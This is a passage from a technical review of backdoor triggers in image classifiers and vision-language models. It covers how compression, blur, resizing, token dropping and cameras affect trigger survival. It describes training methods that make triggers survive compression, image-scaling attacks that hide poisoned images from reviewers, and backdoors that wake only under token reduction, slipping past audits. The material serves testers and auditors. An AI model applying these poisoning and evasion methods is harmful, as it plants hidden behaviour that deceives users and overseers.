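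$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here *C*(0) is 1/√2 and *C* is 1 for every other frequency. The software divides each wave's strength by a number from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. A wave whose strength rounds to zero disappears from the picture. The table has larger numbers for fine waves, because people notice the loss of those waves less.

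In the standard table for brightness, which common JPEG software uses unchanged at quality 50, the number for the finest wave is 99. The wave's strength must therefore reach 49.5, or it is rounded to zero. If the block is otherwise flat and the wave has amplitude *A*, the formula gives a strength of 4*A*, so the wave is lost when *A* is below 12.4. At that amplitude, the wave changes any pixel by at most about 12 grey levels, because no pixel centre falls exactly on the crest.

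The number for the lowest horizontal wave, a gentle change from light to dark across the block, is 11. The wave survives if its strength, 5.66*A*, reaches 5.5, which requires a peak of at least about 1 grey level.

A broad pattern can therefore be about twelve times fainter than the finest one and still survive. At quality 75, both limits roughly halve. These limits are only a guide for real photographs, where the scene's own detail adds to the trigger's waves and can push them above or below the rounding threshold. Trigger detail made only of colour differences is more vulnerable because JPEG usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness.

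Blur also removes fine detail first. If each pixel in a one-pixel checkerboard is replaced by the average of the 3-by-3 area around it, each average combines five pixels of one color with four of the other, leaving a ninth of the original contrast. A solid-colored patch much wider than the blur changes only near its edges.

Random noise works differently because it covers the trigger without removing it. Suppose a detector adds up evidence for a trigger from *M* pixels, each changed by *m* levels, under noise with standard deviation σ. The evidence grows with *M* but the noise only with its square root, so the trigger stands out by:

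$$\frac{mM}{\sigma\sqrt{M}}=\frac{m\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}$$

Changing each of 1,000 pixels by 4 levels produces a signal more than six standard deviations above the noise, even when the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 20 levels.

| Trigger | JPEG at quality 50 | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, high-contrast patch | Survives with softer edges | Survives if wider than the blur | Survives |
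| Smooth picture blended faintly over the frame | Broad shapes survive | Broad shapes survive | Survives |
| Faint pattern of pixel-sized detail | Disappears | Disappears | Survives if it covers many pixels |
| Smooth warp | Survives, because outlines stay displaced | Survives for the same reason | Survives |

### How the predictions compare with the data

The results largely match the predictions for patches and fine patterns. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared a noise pattern, the word "TEST" and a pattern computed to excite chosen neurons in a network, using CIFAR-10 and a set of 224-by-224 face photographs. Before compression, every trigger worked at least 98% of the time. The table gives success rates, in percent, after JPEG compression at quality 50, for ordinary training and for training designed to resist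 compression.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, resistant | Faces, ordinary | Faces, resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6.6 | 98.8 | 11.5 | 81.8 |
| The word "TEST" | 85.6 | 99.4 | 96.1 | 99.5 |
| Neuron-exciting pattern | 54.7 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 99.7 |

Compression made the noise trigger almost ineffective but had little effect on the visible word trigger. The study's abstract reports that compression cuts the success rate of common attacks to below 10%, which is true of the noise trigger on CIFAR-10 but far from true of the word trigger.

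Image size probably explains why the word and the neuron-exciting pattern did better on faces. An 8-by-8-pixel JPEG block covers a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only a twenty-eighth of the width of a face photograph. If a trigger takes up the same share of both images, its shapes are broader relative to the blocks in the face photograph, so more of its signal is in the low frequencies that JPEG keeps. Results on tiny images may therefore understate how well a visible trigger survives in a real system.

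Li and colleagues added noise to the input and found that the solid square still succeeded 100% of the time at a standard deviation of 20 levels. The same square at 20% strength succeeded 99.5% of the time. Accuracy on clean images had fallen below 50% by then, so the classifier became unreliable before the trigger stopped working. However, the comparison lacks a false activation rate, and heavy noise alone may have pushed some images into the target class. The results at 5 levels are better evidence that the trigger survives noise, because both squares succeeded 100% of the time while accuracy was still about 91%. Random changes to hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also had little effect on the trigger.

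A faint trigger can also survive blurring if its pattern is coarse enough. In *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built a trigger from random light and dark cells that change each pixel by only 3 or 4 levels. Each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels in CIFAR-10 and 14 by 14 in larger traffic-sign images, and the pattern is symmetrical so that it survives a flip. The trigger succeeded 95–99% of the time on colour images, and they report that smoothing did not disable it.

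Such a trigger should also survive compression, according to the JPEG calculation. If one half of a block is 4 levels lighter and the other half 4 levels darker, the lowest horizontal wave has a strength of 29, well above the limit of 5.5. Wang and colleagues also calculate that triggers can be fainter in larger images. With four times as many pixels, each pixel needs to change only half as much.

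The prediction for warps was much less accurate. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) compared several attacks on CIFAR-10, including *WaNet*, the warp trigger introduced earlier. The paper's own attack uses ordinary photographs of the target class as triggers. A neural network hides a grey version of one photograph in each poisoned image, and a second network checks that it can recover the hidden picture. An attacker can set up *M* triggers for each of *N* target classes, and each trigger works alone, so a defender has to disable them all.

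The other attacks in the comparison are Input-Aware, which generates a visible pattern for each image, and One-to-N, which changes the brightness of a small corner square to select one of several targets. All figures are attack success rates in percent, and those in the last two columns are averages over four target classes.

| Processing | Input-Aware | WaNet | M-to-N, one target | One-to-N | M-to-N, four targets |
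|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 87.4 | 99.7 |
| Flip | 74.3 | 76.3 | 97.2 | 57.9 | 96.5 |
| Rotation | 75.7 | 17.2 | 95.3 | 51.7 | 95.1 |
| Shrink and pad | 78.6 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 12.9 | 91.6 |
| Crop and resize | 81.7 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 87.6 | 96.4 |
| Gaussian blurring | 70.6 | 12.2 | 85.0 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 47.4 | 68.3 | 47.7 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 44.8 | 57.7 | 44.1 |

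The warp survived shrinking and cropping almost perfectly but failed after blurring and compression, even though neither of those moves outlines. The model had probably learned something other than the displaced outlines, perhaps the faint traces that warping software leaves at the scale of single pixels when it interpolates new pixel values from the old ones. Blurring and JPEG compression would remove those traces.

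The M-to-N trigger still works well after movement, perhaps because the hidden photograph is spread across the whole image. JPEG compression halves its success rate, however, and Hou and colleagues attribute the drop to the fine detail the trigger adds. One-to-N's visible square did better under compression, as the calculation predicts, but its success rate fell to 13% after shrinking and padding. No attack in the table did best against every kind of processing.

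The comparison has some weaknesses. Hou and colleagues rebuilt One-to-N because its code was unavailable, and it started from a lower success rate than the others. One-to-N's corner square also kept 58% after a flip, whereas Li and colleagues' square kept 1%. Training may have included flips in one case but not the other, so these percentages reflect the particular models as much as the types of trigger.

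### What newer tests add

Work from 2026 largely confirms that compression removes faint, fine triggers, but its results for warps are less clear. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) compressed the images before training as well as before testing, as would happen to a dataset that people store and download. With a neural-network compressor and a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, the FTrojan trigger, which changes an image's fine frequencies, succeeded only 12.5% of the time. *Narcissus*, the clean-label attack mentioned earlier, succeeded 17.3% of the time on traffic signs.

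The warp, however, still worked 77.6% of the time, and 75.1% with JPEG 2000, which uses a different transform from JPEG. This may be because the classifier was trained on compressed warps and could learn whatever remained of them, while Hou and colleagues presumably applied compression only after training. The two tests also used different compressors and image sizes. When Li, Chen and Chen used another classifier, MobileNetV2, the warp's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.7%. Whether the warp survives compression evidently depends on the model, so a tester can't predict it from the trigger alone.

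A model can easily learn some patterns that are hard to preserve. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, looked for a faint pattern that would stand out as much as possible from natural images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. For a pattern *g* with values between −1 and 1, their score is:

$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, and λ and β are positive weights. The score is highest when every pixel is the opposite of its neighbours, as on a checkerboard. This clean-label attack succeeded 95.7% of the time with changes of 10 levels and 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10's 50,000-image training set.

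Blur would remove most of this pattern, but the effect of JPEG is harder to predict. Most of a checkerboard's strength is in JPEG's finest wave, and in a flat block that wave should survive quality 50 if the checkerboard changes pixels by more than about 7.5 levels. At 10 levels the wave would remain, but compression would make the pattern strong in the middle of each block and very faint at the corners, and the model may not recognise it. Only a test can show whether the model still responds to the part of the trigger that remains.

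Bolder triggers survive ordinary compression. *BadDet+* (2026) tests backdoors in object detectors and finds that JPEG weakens them somewhat, mainly at settings that also harm normal detection. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) infers that the trigger of the BadEncoder attack stops working only at quality 20, the lowest it tried. The fluorescent ink that *FIGhost* (2025) uses as a physical trigger still worked at least 96% of the time with compressed images.

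### Training a trigger to survive compression

An attacker who controls training can make even a fragile trigger survive, as the "resistant" columns in Xue and colleagues' results show. Their method trains the model on each triggered image $x_b$ together with a compressed copy $x_{bc}$. The loss for each pair is:

$$L=L_0(x_b)+L_0(x_{bc})+\alpha\,L_{FC}(x_b,x_{bc})$$

$L_0$ is the usual classification loss, which here rewards predicting the attacker's target label. $L_{FC}$ measures how far apart the two images are in the last one or two layers of the network, and α sets the weight of that distance. The loss therefore trains the model to respond to the compressed trigger as it does to the original.

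Xue and colleagues used JPEG, JPEG 2000 and WebP copies in training. At JPEG qualities above 30, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was almost as high as without compression. On faces, it was above 80% at qualities above 50, but the noise trigger did poorly below that. Even with this training, a model can't recognise detail that compression has removed.

The backdoor also survived compression formats that were not used in training. When JPEG was the only compression format used in training, the noise trigger on CIFAR-10 succeeded 68% of the time under JPEG 2000 and 72% under WebP, so switching formats is not a dependable defence. But the main comparison is with models trained without compressed triggers, so it doesn't show how much the extra loss term contributes. Adding compressed copies to the training data may explain much of the robustness, and an attacker who controls only that data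 could add them too.

Li, Chen and Chen show that such an attacker can also protect the trigger when preparing the files, because many compressors can use more data for some parts of an image than for others. The victim then opens the files with ordinary software. The method raised FTrojan's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 12.5% to 94.9%.

A control experiment suggests that the special compression used to protect the trigger became part of it. With this compression but without the original trigger, models still gave the target label for 41–48% of images, compared with below 1% without either. The protected trigger was also fragile, succeeding only 17.9% of the time on traffic signs after one more round of JPEG compression at quality 75.

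Their other method uses differences in compression quality as the trigger. The poisoned images have sharper and softer regions in a chequered layout that people find hard to see. This attack succeeded almost 100% of the time in the main tests. After recompression at quality 75, it succeeded 95.7% of the time with a 2-by-2 layout and 88.9% with an 8-by-8 layout. At quality 50, the rates were 79.6% and 73.3%, so the 2-by-2 layout, which has larger regions, survived better at both settings.

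Recompressing files on arrival could therefore stop some triggers but leave others almost intact. A tester needs to reproduce every round of compression in the real system, including any before training.

### Patterns that appear only after downscaling

Ordinary downscaling usually weakens a trigger, because it shrinks a small sticker to a few pixels wide and destroys fine detail. Halving an image by averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels completely removes a one-pixel checkerboard, because the light and dark pixels cancel out.

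An image-scaling attack uses resizing to create a trigger. Some resizing methods ignore most of the pixels in a large image, so an attacker can hide a pattern in the few that affect the result. The full-size picture looks almost normal, and the trigger appears only in the small version that the model receives.

When software reduces an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, each output pixel corresponds to a 4-by-4 group in the original. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies only one of those 16 pixels, so an attacker can control the whole result by changing 6.25% of the original image. Simple bilinear resizing, which blends the nearest pixels, uses four of the 16. Area averaging uses all 16, so changing one pixel in each group alters the output by at most 16 brightness levels, even if that pixel goes from black to white.

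The same trick can hide a poisoned training image from a reviewer. At full size, the reviewer might see a bird labeled "bird", while the model trains on a small picture of a dog with a trigger, under the same label. What is effectively a dirty-label attack would then look clean-label to the reviewer.

An image-scaling attack requires the attacker to know the resizing method and the final size. Cropping before resizing can shift the sampling grid so that it misses the altered pixels, and compression can blur them into their neighbours. The attacker must also control the image file, so the attack can't be carried out by placing an object in front of a camera. Testers can check for these attacks by resizing images to the model's input size with the deployed code, comparing the results with area-averaged copies, and investigating any pattern that appears in only one version.

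## Digital triggers in vision-language models

Most of the classifiers in the tests so far were trained from scratch on images 32 pixels wide. A vision-language model (VLM) takes larger images, answers in sentences and usually starts from an image encoder pretrained on a huge set of captioned images. CLIP, a common choice, was trained on 400 million. Some of these differences help a trigger survive and others hinder it.

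LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that appears in many backdoor studies, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, about 110 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Its encoder cuts the image into 576 tiles and turns each into a visual token that the language model processes alongside words. Larger images leave room for broader trigger shapes, which survive JPEG better. But most photographs are larger still. Suppose an attacker pastes a patch 30 pixels wide onto a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels. If the software pads the photograph to a square and shrinks it to 336 pixels, the patch ends up about 16 pixels wide, slightly wider than a single tile. If the software instead scales the shorter side to 336 pixels and keeps only the centre, it cuts 80 of the original pixels from both the left and the right, and a patch in the corner disappears.

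LLaVA-1.6 divides a large image into sections, encodes each one in detail and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image. The language model may therefore receive the trigger twice, at two sizes, or a boundary between sections may split it. A generic resizing script could fail to reproduce these effects, so tests should use the model's own preprocessing code.

People who adapt a VLM to a new task often freeze the encoder and train only the language model and the projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into visual tokens. A poisoned dataset then can't make the encoder more sensitive to the trigger. A trigger the encoder already represents well, such as a recognisable picture, should therefore work better than a faint pattern that barely changes the encoder's output.

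The model writes its answer *y* one token at a time, where a text token is a word or part of one. Given an image *I* and the user's text *x*, the probability of the whole answer is:

$$p(y\mid x,I)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,I)$$

To make a vision-language model output a fixed target sentence, a trigger has to get every token right, whereas a trigger for a classifier only has to cause one wrong label. Each token depends on those before it, though, so a trigger that produces the first few words may need little further influence to produce the rest. An attacker can also put a trigger in the user's text, which image processing doesn't affect.

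### Which triggers a VLM learns

*BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark, compares trigger families on the versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL with about 7 billion parameters. For each attack, the researchers added about 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones (a poisoning rate of roughly 1%) and kept the encoder frozen. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for three of the five behaviours they tried to plant: a fixed refusal, a fixed phrase at the end of a normal answer, and answers that treat any picture as the Mona Lisa.

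| Trigger | LLaVA, refusal | LLaVA, added phrase | LLaVA, Mona Lisa | Qwen, refusal | Qwen, added phrase | Qwen, Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in the user's text | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Small patch of noise | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Wave pattern over the image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Hello Kitty blended over the image | 97.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 64.3 | 29.9 | 72.2 |
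| One fixed picture in place of the image | 99.9 | – | 98.9 | 94.9 | – | 79.1 |

Without the trigger, each of these behaviours appeared in at most 0.2% of answers. The text trigger worked nearly every time on both models, while the image triggers ranged from useless to almost perfect. The blended picture worked much less often on Qwen than on LLaVA, so a result for one VLM may not hold for another.

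The researchers attribute the failure of the wave pattern, the benchmark's frequency-based trigger, to the models' robustness to such patterns. Image processing is an unlikely cause, because the pattern's broad stripes, about six in all, change the brightness by up to 40 levels, and neither shrinking nor JPEG compression would remove anything so coarse. More likely, the models never learned the pattern, perhaps because a pretrained encoder treats a smooth change in brightness much like a change in lighting.

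The patch did badly for a different reason: 200 examples must have been too few to learn from. When the researchers raised the poisoning rate to 5%, the patch made LLaVA refuse 99.3% of the time and add the phrase 95.5% of the time. The encoder was still frozen, so it must have passed on enough information about the patch. The patch also appeared at random positions, which probably made it harder to learn. The Mona Lisa behaviour reached only 59.5% at the higher rate, but 98.4% when the researchers also trained the encoder.

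Other studies find a smaller gap between patches and blended pictures. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), a patch succeeded 71–95% of the time on three captioning datasets with BLIP-2, and a blended picture succeeded every time. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained only LLaVA-1.5's projector, at a poisoning rate of 5%. On captions, the patch succeeded 100% of the time, a blended picture 99.9% and the *WaNet* warp 99.5%. The failures in *BackdoorVLM* are therefore weak evidence that VLMs resist small patches.

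Lyu found that trigger patches 5 or 10 pixels wide succeeded less often than larger ones, while their position made little difference. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) reports that its attack worked at all six positions and all four sizes tested, from 15 to 30 pixels wide. Shrinking the trigger after training is also worth testing, since a model that has learned a 30-pixel patch may not recognise it at 15 pixels.

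Text can also confound a test of a visual trigger. *BackdoorVLM* includes attacks that combine a rare word with a patch. On LLaVA, the word alone produced the refusal 100% of the time and the patch alone never did. If the combined trigger still worked after the image was compressed, a tester might conclude that the patch had survived, even though it had never contributed to the attack. Testing the word and the patch separately avoids this mistake.

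An attacker can make both the image and text halves of a trigger necessary by adding training examples that contain only one half and have normal answers. When the trigger combined a specially computed patch with a short string of letters, the text alone produced the refusal 9.3% of the time, and the two together did so 98.8% of the time. But when it combined the plain noise patch with a word, the word alone still produced the refusal 79.1% of the time.

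### Pictures unlike the training data

An attacker who poisons a dataset may not know what kind of pictures the trained model will be given. To study this, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, altered the training data and tested on ordinary photographs. They used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in an expressionist or realist style, and language models to shorten or expand the questions and answers. The main model was OpenFlamingo, the poisoning rate was 5% and the target answer was "banana". The table gives attack success rates in percent on photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes.

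| Trigger | Trained on expressionist pictures | Trained on realist pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Blended picture | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 51.5 | 1.0 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Pattern generated for each image (Input-Aware) | 32.7 | 7.5 |
| Trigger computed from the model (Dual-Key) | 97.4 | 39.9 |

To compare attacks that start from different levels, Liang and colleagues use a score that amounts to:

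$$G=\min\left(\frac{A_{\text{shifted}}}{A_{\text{original}}},\,1\right)$$

Here $A_{\text{original}}$ and $A_{\text{shifted}}$ are the success rates after training on the original and altered data, respectively. (The formula printed in the study has the two rates in the wrong order, but the reported scores match this ratio.) The blended picture's scores, averaged over two test sets, were 0.99 and 0.98 for the two styles, and the patch's were 0.11 and 0.18. Because the score is a ratio, a weak attack that stays weak can also score 1, so the success rates need to be reported with it.

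Changes to the text weakened attacks less. Text triggers made of unusual characters kept working when the questions changed, but a trigger based on a particular writing style did not work well. Changing the answers generally made attacks more successful.

Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a trigger carries over best when it is distinctive and does not depend on a particular model or on the content of the images. This fits the failure of the warp, which only distorts the underlying image. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because a plain patch, which doesn't depend on the image, also failed.

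Their other explanation is that the trigger competes with the rest of the picture for influence over the answer. A blended picture covers and weakens the scene, so the trigger tends to determine the answer. A patch leaves the scene intact, and the model may learn to respond to the patch only when it appears with the style of the training pictures. An experiment supports this explanation, because the patch still worked when 90% of the training pictures were restyled and 10% were ordinary. The small share of ordinary pictures was enough to separate the patch from the style.

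The team then designed a yellow oval and placed it over the parts of each picture that most influenced the answer. This raised the score from below 0.2 for the plain patch to about 0.8 on OpenFlamingo and a related model, Otter. On BLIP-2, the oval scored only 0.21 and 0.26.

These experiments leave the trigger's pixels unchanged, so they don't test the effects of compression or resizing. They matter to a tester because a trigger can fail even when every processing step preserves it. A trigger could become less effective in the same way if the attacker trains on generated pictures and the tester uses real photographs, much as the generated red flower did earlier.

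### Shrinking, flipping and busy backgrounds

Direct tests of image processing on recent VLMs are rare. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran one on LLaVA-1.6 in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*. Their "programmable backdoor" makes the model describe a small picture inserted in the corner of an image and ignore the main scene. Because the model learns this as a general rule, the attacker can choose a new false caption after training by inserting a different picture.

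They also made a less visible version, in which faint noise in the corner makes the encoder respond as if the small picture were there. An attack succeeds if a text-comparison model rates the similarity between the VLM's caption and the target caption above 0.6, so the wording need not match. The table compares the success rates (%) of both versions with that of an ordinary patch in a fixed position.

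| Trigger | No change | Shrink and pad | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Inserted picture | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| Noise of up to 16 levels | 93.5 | 86.8 | 85.7 |

The fixed patch failed just as the grey square did on CIFAR-10, so a large pretrained encoder does not by itself make a trigger work in other positions. The inserted picture was also in a fixed corner during training, yet it survived, probably because the encoder can recognise a pig anywhere in an image, whereas an arbitrary patch doesn't match anything it has learned. The noise held up partly because the researchers found an earlier version sensitive to such changes and recomputed it to work across a range of them.

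Fainter noise often failed, evidently because the scene's own texture masked it. In a test with one fixed target caption, noise of up to 8 levels succeeded on 42.3% of new images. Blurring the corner of each image before adding the noise raised the rate to 92.2%. At 16 levels, the same step raised it from 64.8% to 95.0%. Tests of faint triggers should therefore include plain walls and skies as well as foliage and crowds, with results reported separately for plain and busy scenes. Blurring the image after adding the noise would probably destroy the trigger.

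Both triggers also succeeded less often at lower resolution. With inserted pictures 64 pixels wide, the visible trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time and the 8-level noise 69.0%. With pictures 32 pixels wide, the rates fell to 72.3% and 37.0%.

Lin and colleagues also showed the triggers to a clean model, a control that many VLM studies omit. The clean model gave the target caption for 43.3% of images with a visible inserted picture, presumably because any captioning model may mention the inserted picture, such as a pig in the corner. The backdoor therefore accounts for only about half of the 92.0% success rate. The noise triggers produced the target caption in the clean model less than 2% of the time, so almost all of their success comes from the backdoor.

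### What is known about JPEG and cropping

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) also note in *Privacy-Shielded Image Compression* that backdoor studies tend to ignore compression. There is therefore little evidence on JPEG in VLMs, and some of it concerns only parts of VLMs, or perturbations other than JPEG.

The trigger that stopped working at quality 20 in *BackdoorIDS* was for a small encoder, ResNet-18, tested on photographs of house numbers. The researchers inferred the failure because their detector flagged fewer triggered images at that quality, but the attack did not succeed more often. The trigger probably no longer worked in the images the detector missed.

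They ran the same test on a CLIP encoder, which is closer to what a VLM uses. Below JPEG quality 40, the detector could no longer pick out triggered images, which the researchers attribute to the loss of fine detail. We can't tell from this whether the trigger still worked. They also tried the detector on LLaVA-1.5, but reported JPEG results only for the two separate encoders.

*IAG* (2025) tests a backdoor in complete VLMs against JPEG compression and two smoothing filters. The backdoor makes a model locate the wrong object in a picture. A neural network trained together with the VLM generates a new trigger for each image, so the attack does not represent dataset poisoning with a fixed patch or a blended picture well.

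*PrivMark* (2026) offers indirect evidence of how LLaVA-1.5 handles faint patterns after ordinary image processing. It adds a perturbation to a photograph so that VLMs decline to reveal private details. There is no backdoor, but the perturbation has to survive the same processing as a trigger would. LLaVA refused 72.7% of requests about the protected images and 2.8% about unprotected ones. It still refused 71.2% after the researchers shrank the protected images to 90% of their size, but only 44.8% after JPEG compression at quality 90 and 23.7% at quality 50. Even mild compression lowered the refusal rate far more than mild resizing, as one would expect of a pattern with fine detail.

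Triggers that are recognisable objects seem to survive image processing much better. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), an object trigger in a robot-control model succeeded at least 87% of the time under heavy JPEG compression or added noise.

No published test appears to measure attack success over a range of JPEG qualities on a complete, current VLM with an ordinary patch or blended trigger. No study appears to have tested cropping directly on a current VLM. *BackdoorVLM* provides indirect evidence about cropping by mapping which image regions influenced the encoder. The influence was concentrated on the patch but spread out for the blended picture, and the researchers suggest that part of a blended picture may be enough to activate the backdoor. If so, a blended trigger should tolerate a crop that would remove a patch. However, the maps cover only two images, and nobody cropped them.

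Future tests of cropping should record how much of the trigger remains in each image, because an average over all images would mix those that kept the whole trigger with those that lost it.

### Discarding visual tokens

Some processing happens after the encoder. Hundreds of visual tokens make a VLM slow and expensive to run, so operators increasingly discard those that seem unimportant. NVIDIA and Intel both offer this option in their software for serving models, and operators can turn it on without changing the model's weights.

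Token reduction is not a dependable defence against backdoor triggers. Zhang and colleagues tested seven token-reduction methods on LLaVA-1.5, keeping 64 visual tokens per image. Ordinary patch triggers were almost unaffected, with success rates of at least 99.5% on captions and 95.6% on questions about pictures. The hidden, sample-specific pattern of Li, Li and colleagues was more fragile, but the effect depended on the method. On questions, its success rate fell from 98.1% to 14.7% under DivPrune, which keeps a varied selection of tokens, but was 98.8% under FastV, which drops tokens that receive little attention early in the language model.

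Zhang and colleagues showed that a backdoor can also stay dormant while the model uses all its visual tokens and become active when the operator discards some. The trigger produced the attacker's output less than 1% of the time with all tokens present, and 93–99.8% of the time with reduced tokens, depending on the method and task. Discarding tokens tends to remove the trigger's surroundings but keep the trigger, which then makes up a larger share of what the language model receives. The effect also appeared in a larger LLaVA model and in two versions of Qwen3-VL.

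An auditor who tests the downloaded model with all its tokens could therefore pass a model that misbehaves once deployed. The test has to use the same token reduction method and the same number of tokens as the deployed system, and the auditor should repeat it whenever the operator changes either. The auditor should also test the clean model with these settings, because token reduction changes ordinary answers too. In these experiments, it lowered the captioning score of the model with the patch backdoor from 139 to between 113 and 121 on images without a trigger.

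## Printed patterns and everyday objects in front of a camera

An attacker can add a digital trigger to every image with exactly the same pixel values. The pixel values produced by a printed pattern or a real object depend on the material, the light, the camera and the distance, and any of these can differ between the training photographs and the attack.

### What printing and photographing change

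A screen makes colours by emitting red, green and blue light, whereas ink makes them by absorbing some of the light that hits the paper. Ordinary inks can't match a screen's most vivid greens and blues, so those colours print duller. Many printers also make intermediate shades from tiny dots, and detail finer than the dots is lost.

The camera then records roughly the ink's colour multiplied by the light's colour and brightness. A print that looks neutral in daylight turns yellowish under a warm lamp, and the camera's automatic colour balance may only partly correct this. Such shifts can exceed 16 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, more than many faint digital triggers change a pixel. A trigger made of light and dark shapes can survive a shift that affects the whole picture, but a trigger that depends on an exact shade may not.

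Glare does more local damage. Glossy paper, balloons and sunglasses reflect lamps and the sun. Where the reflection is bright enough to saturate the sensor, the picture is plain white, and no later processing can recover what was on the surface there.

A flat trigger looks narrower as it turns away from the camera. A sticker turned by an angle θ appears at cos θ of its full width, so at 60° it looks half as wide. From close up, its near edge also looks larger than its far edge. A ball has the same outline from every side, which is one reason to expect solid objects to tolerate a change of viewpoint better than prints do.

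Poor focus spreads each point of the trigger into a small disc. The disc's width in pixels is approximately:

$$b=fA\left|\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{s}\right|$$

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *A* is the width of the lens opening, *d* is the distance to the object and *s* is the distance at which objects look sharpest. If a phone with a focal length of 3,000 pixels and an opening of 2.5 mm is focused at 1 metre, a print half a metre away has a blur 7.5 pixels wide. Shrinking the photograph from 3,024 pixels to 224 reduces the blur to about half a pixel. Focus therefore matters mainly for models that use most of the camera's resolution.

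Sensor noise matters more as the light fades. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, its count varies by about √*N*, which is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. Shrinking the picture by averaging removes much of this noise, so a large object should remain visible at dusk when a small, faint print may not.

### How many pixels a distant object covers

Distance can do more harm than any of these effects. The width of an object in the picture, in pixels, follows from similar triangles:

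$$w=\frac{fW}{d}$$

*W* is the object's real width, and *f* and *d* are the focal length and distance as before. The front camera in the nuScenes driving dataset has a focal length of about 1,266 pixels and produces images 1,600 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole frame to LLaVA-1.5's input width of 336 pixels reduces every width to 21% of its original size. The table gives widths in pixels for a 30 cm balloon and a 7.6 cm sticky note facing the camera.

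| Distance | Balloon, original image | Balloon, after shrinking | Sticky note, original image | Sticky note, after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 76 | 16 | 19 | 4.0 |
| 10 m | 38 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| 20 m | 19 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 m | 13 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 40 m | 9.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

At 10 metres, the balloon covers about a quarter of one of the 14-by-14-pixel tiles that LLaVA's encoder processes. At 30 metres, it covers about 3% of a tile, because its area in the image falls with the square of the distance.

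The same formula gives a trigger's maximum range. If a model needed the trigger to be at least 15 pixels wide, the balloon would work only within 5.3 metres of the camera, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in under 0.4 seconds. The 15-pixel minimum is an assumption, and a tester would have to measure the real limit for each model and object.

The range changes with the preprocessing. If software scales the image's 900-pixel height to 336 and keeps the central square, the balloon is 14 pixels wide at 10 metres, but the crop removes anything at that distance more than about 3.6 metres to either side of the camera's line of sight. A model that processes a large image in sections may keep more of the original detail.

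A moving car adds motion blur. An object *x* metres to the side slides across the picture at about *fxv*/*d*² pixels per second, where *v* is the car's speed. If the balloon is 3 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, its image smears by about 5 pixels during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. The balloon is 38 pixels wide in the original image, so it should stay recognisable. At night the exposure might be three times as long, and a smear of 16 pixels would blend a sticky note into its surroundings. Getting closer doesn't fully solve this, because halving the distance doubles the trigger's width but quadruples the smear.

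### A sticky note and two pairs of glasses

In an early demonstration with a real object, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their detector, which had learned the trigger from yellow squares edited into training images, labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. That figure is the detector's score for one picture, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack works. One success in one trial gives a Wilson interval of 21% to 100% for the attack's success rate.

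The training images probably helped the note work. The team had scaled the edited-in square to the size of each sign, and the signs appeared at many sizes, so the detector had learned to recognize squares of many sizes. The team had no data on the signs' angles, so it could not tilt the squares to match.

Chen and colleagues used a pair of black sunglasses and a pair of red-framed reading glasses as triggers. Five friends wore each pair and posed at five angles, which gave 50 photographs. To test one person's photographs, the team trained a face-recognition model on poisoned photographs of the other four, so the model had not been trained on the test face. They also had to poison the training set with pictures that had the glasses faintly edited in.

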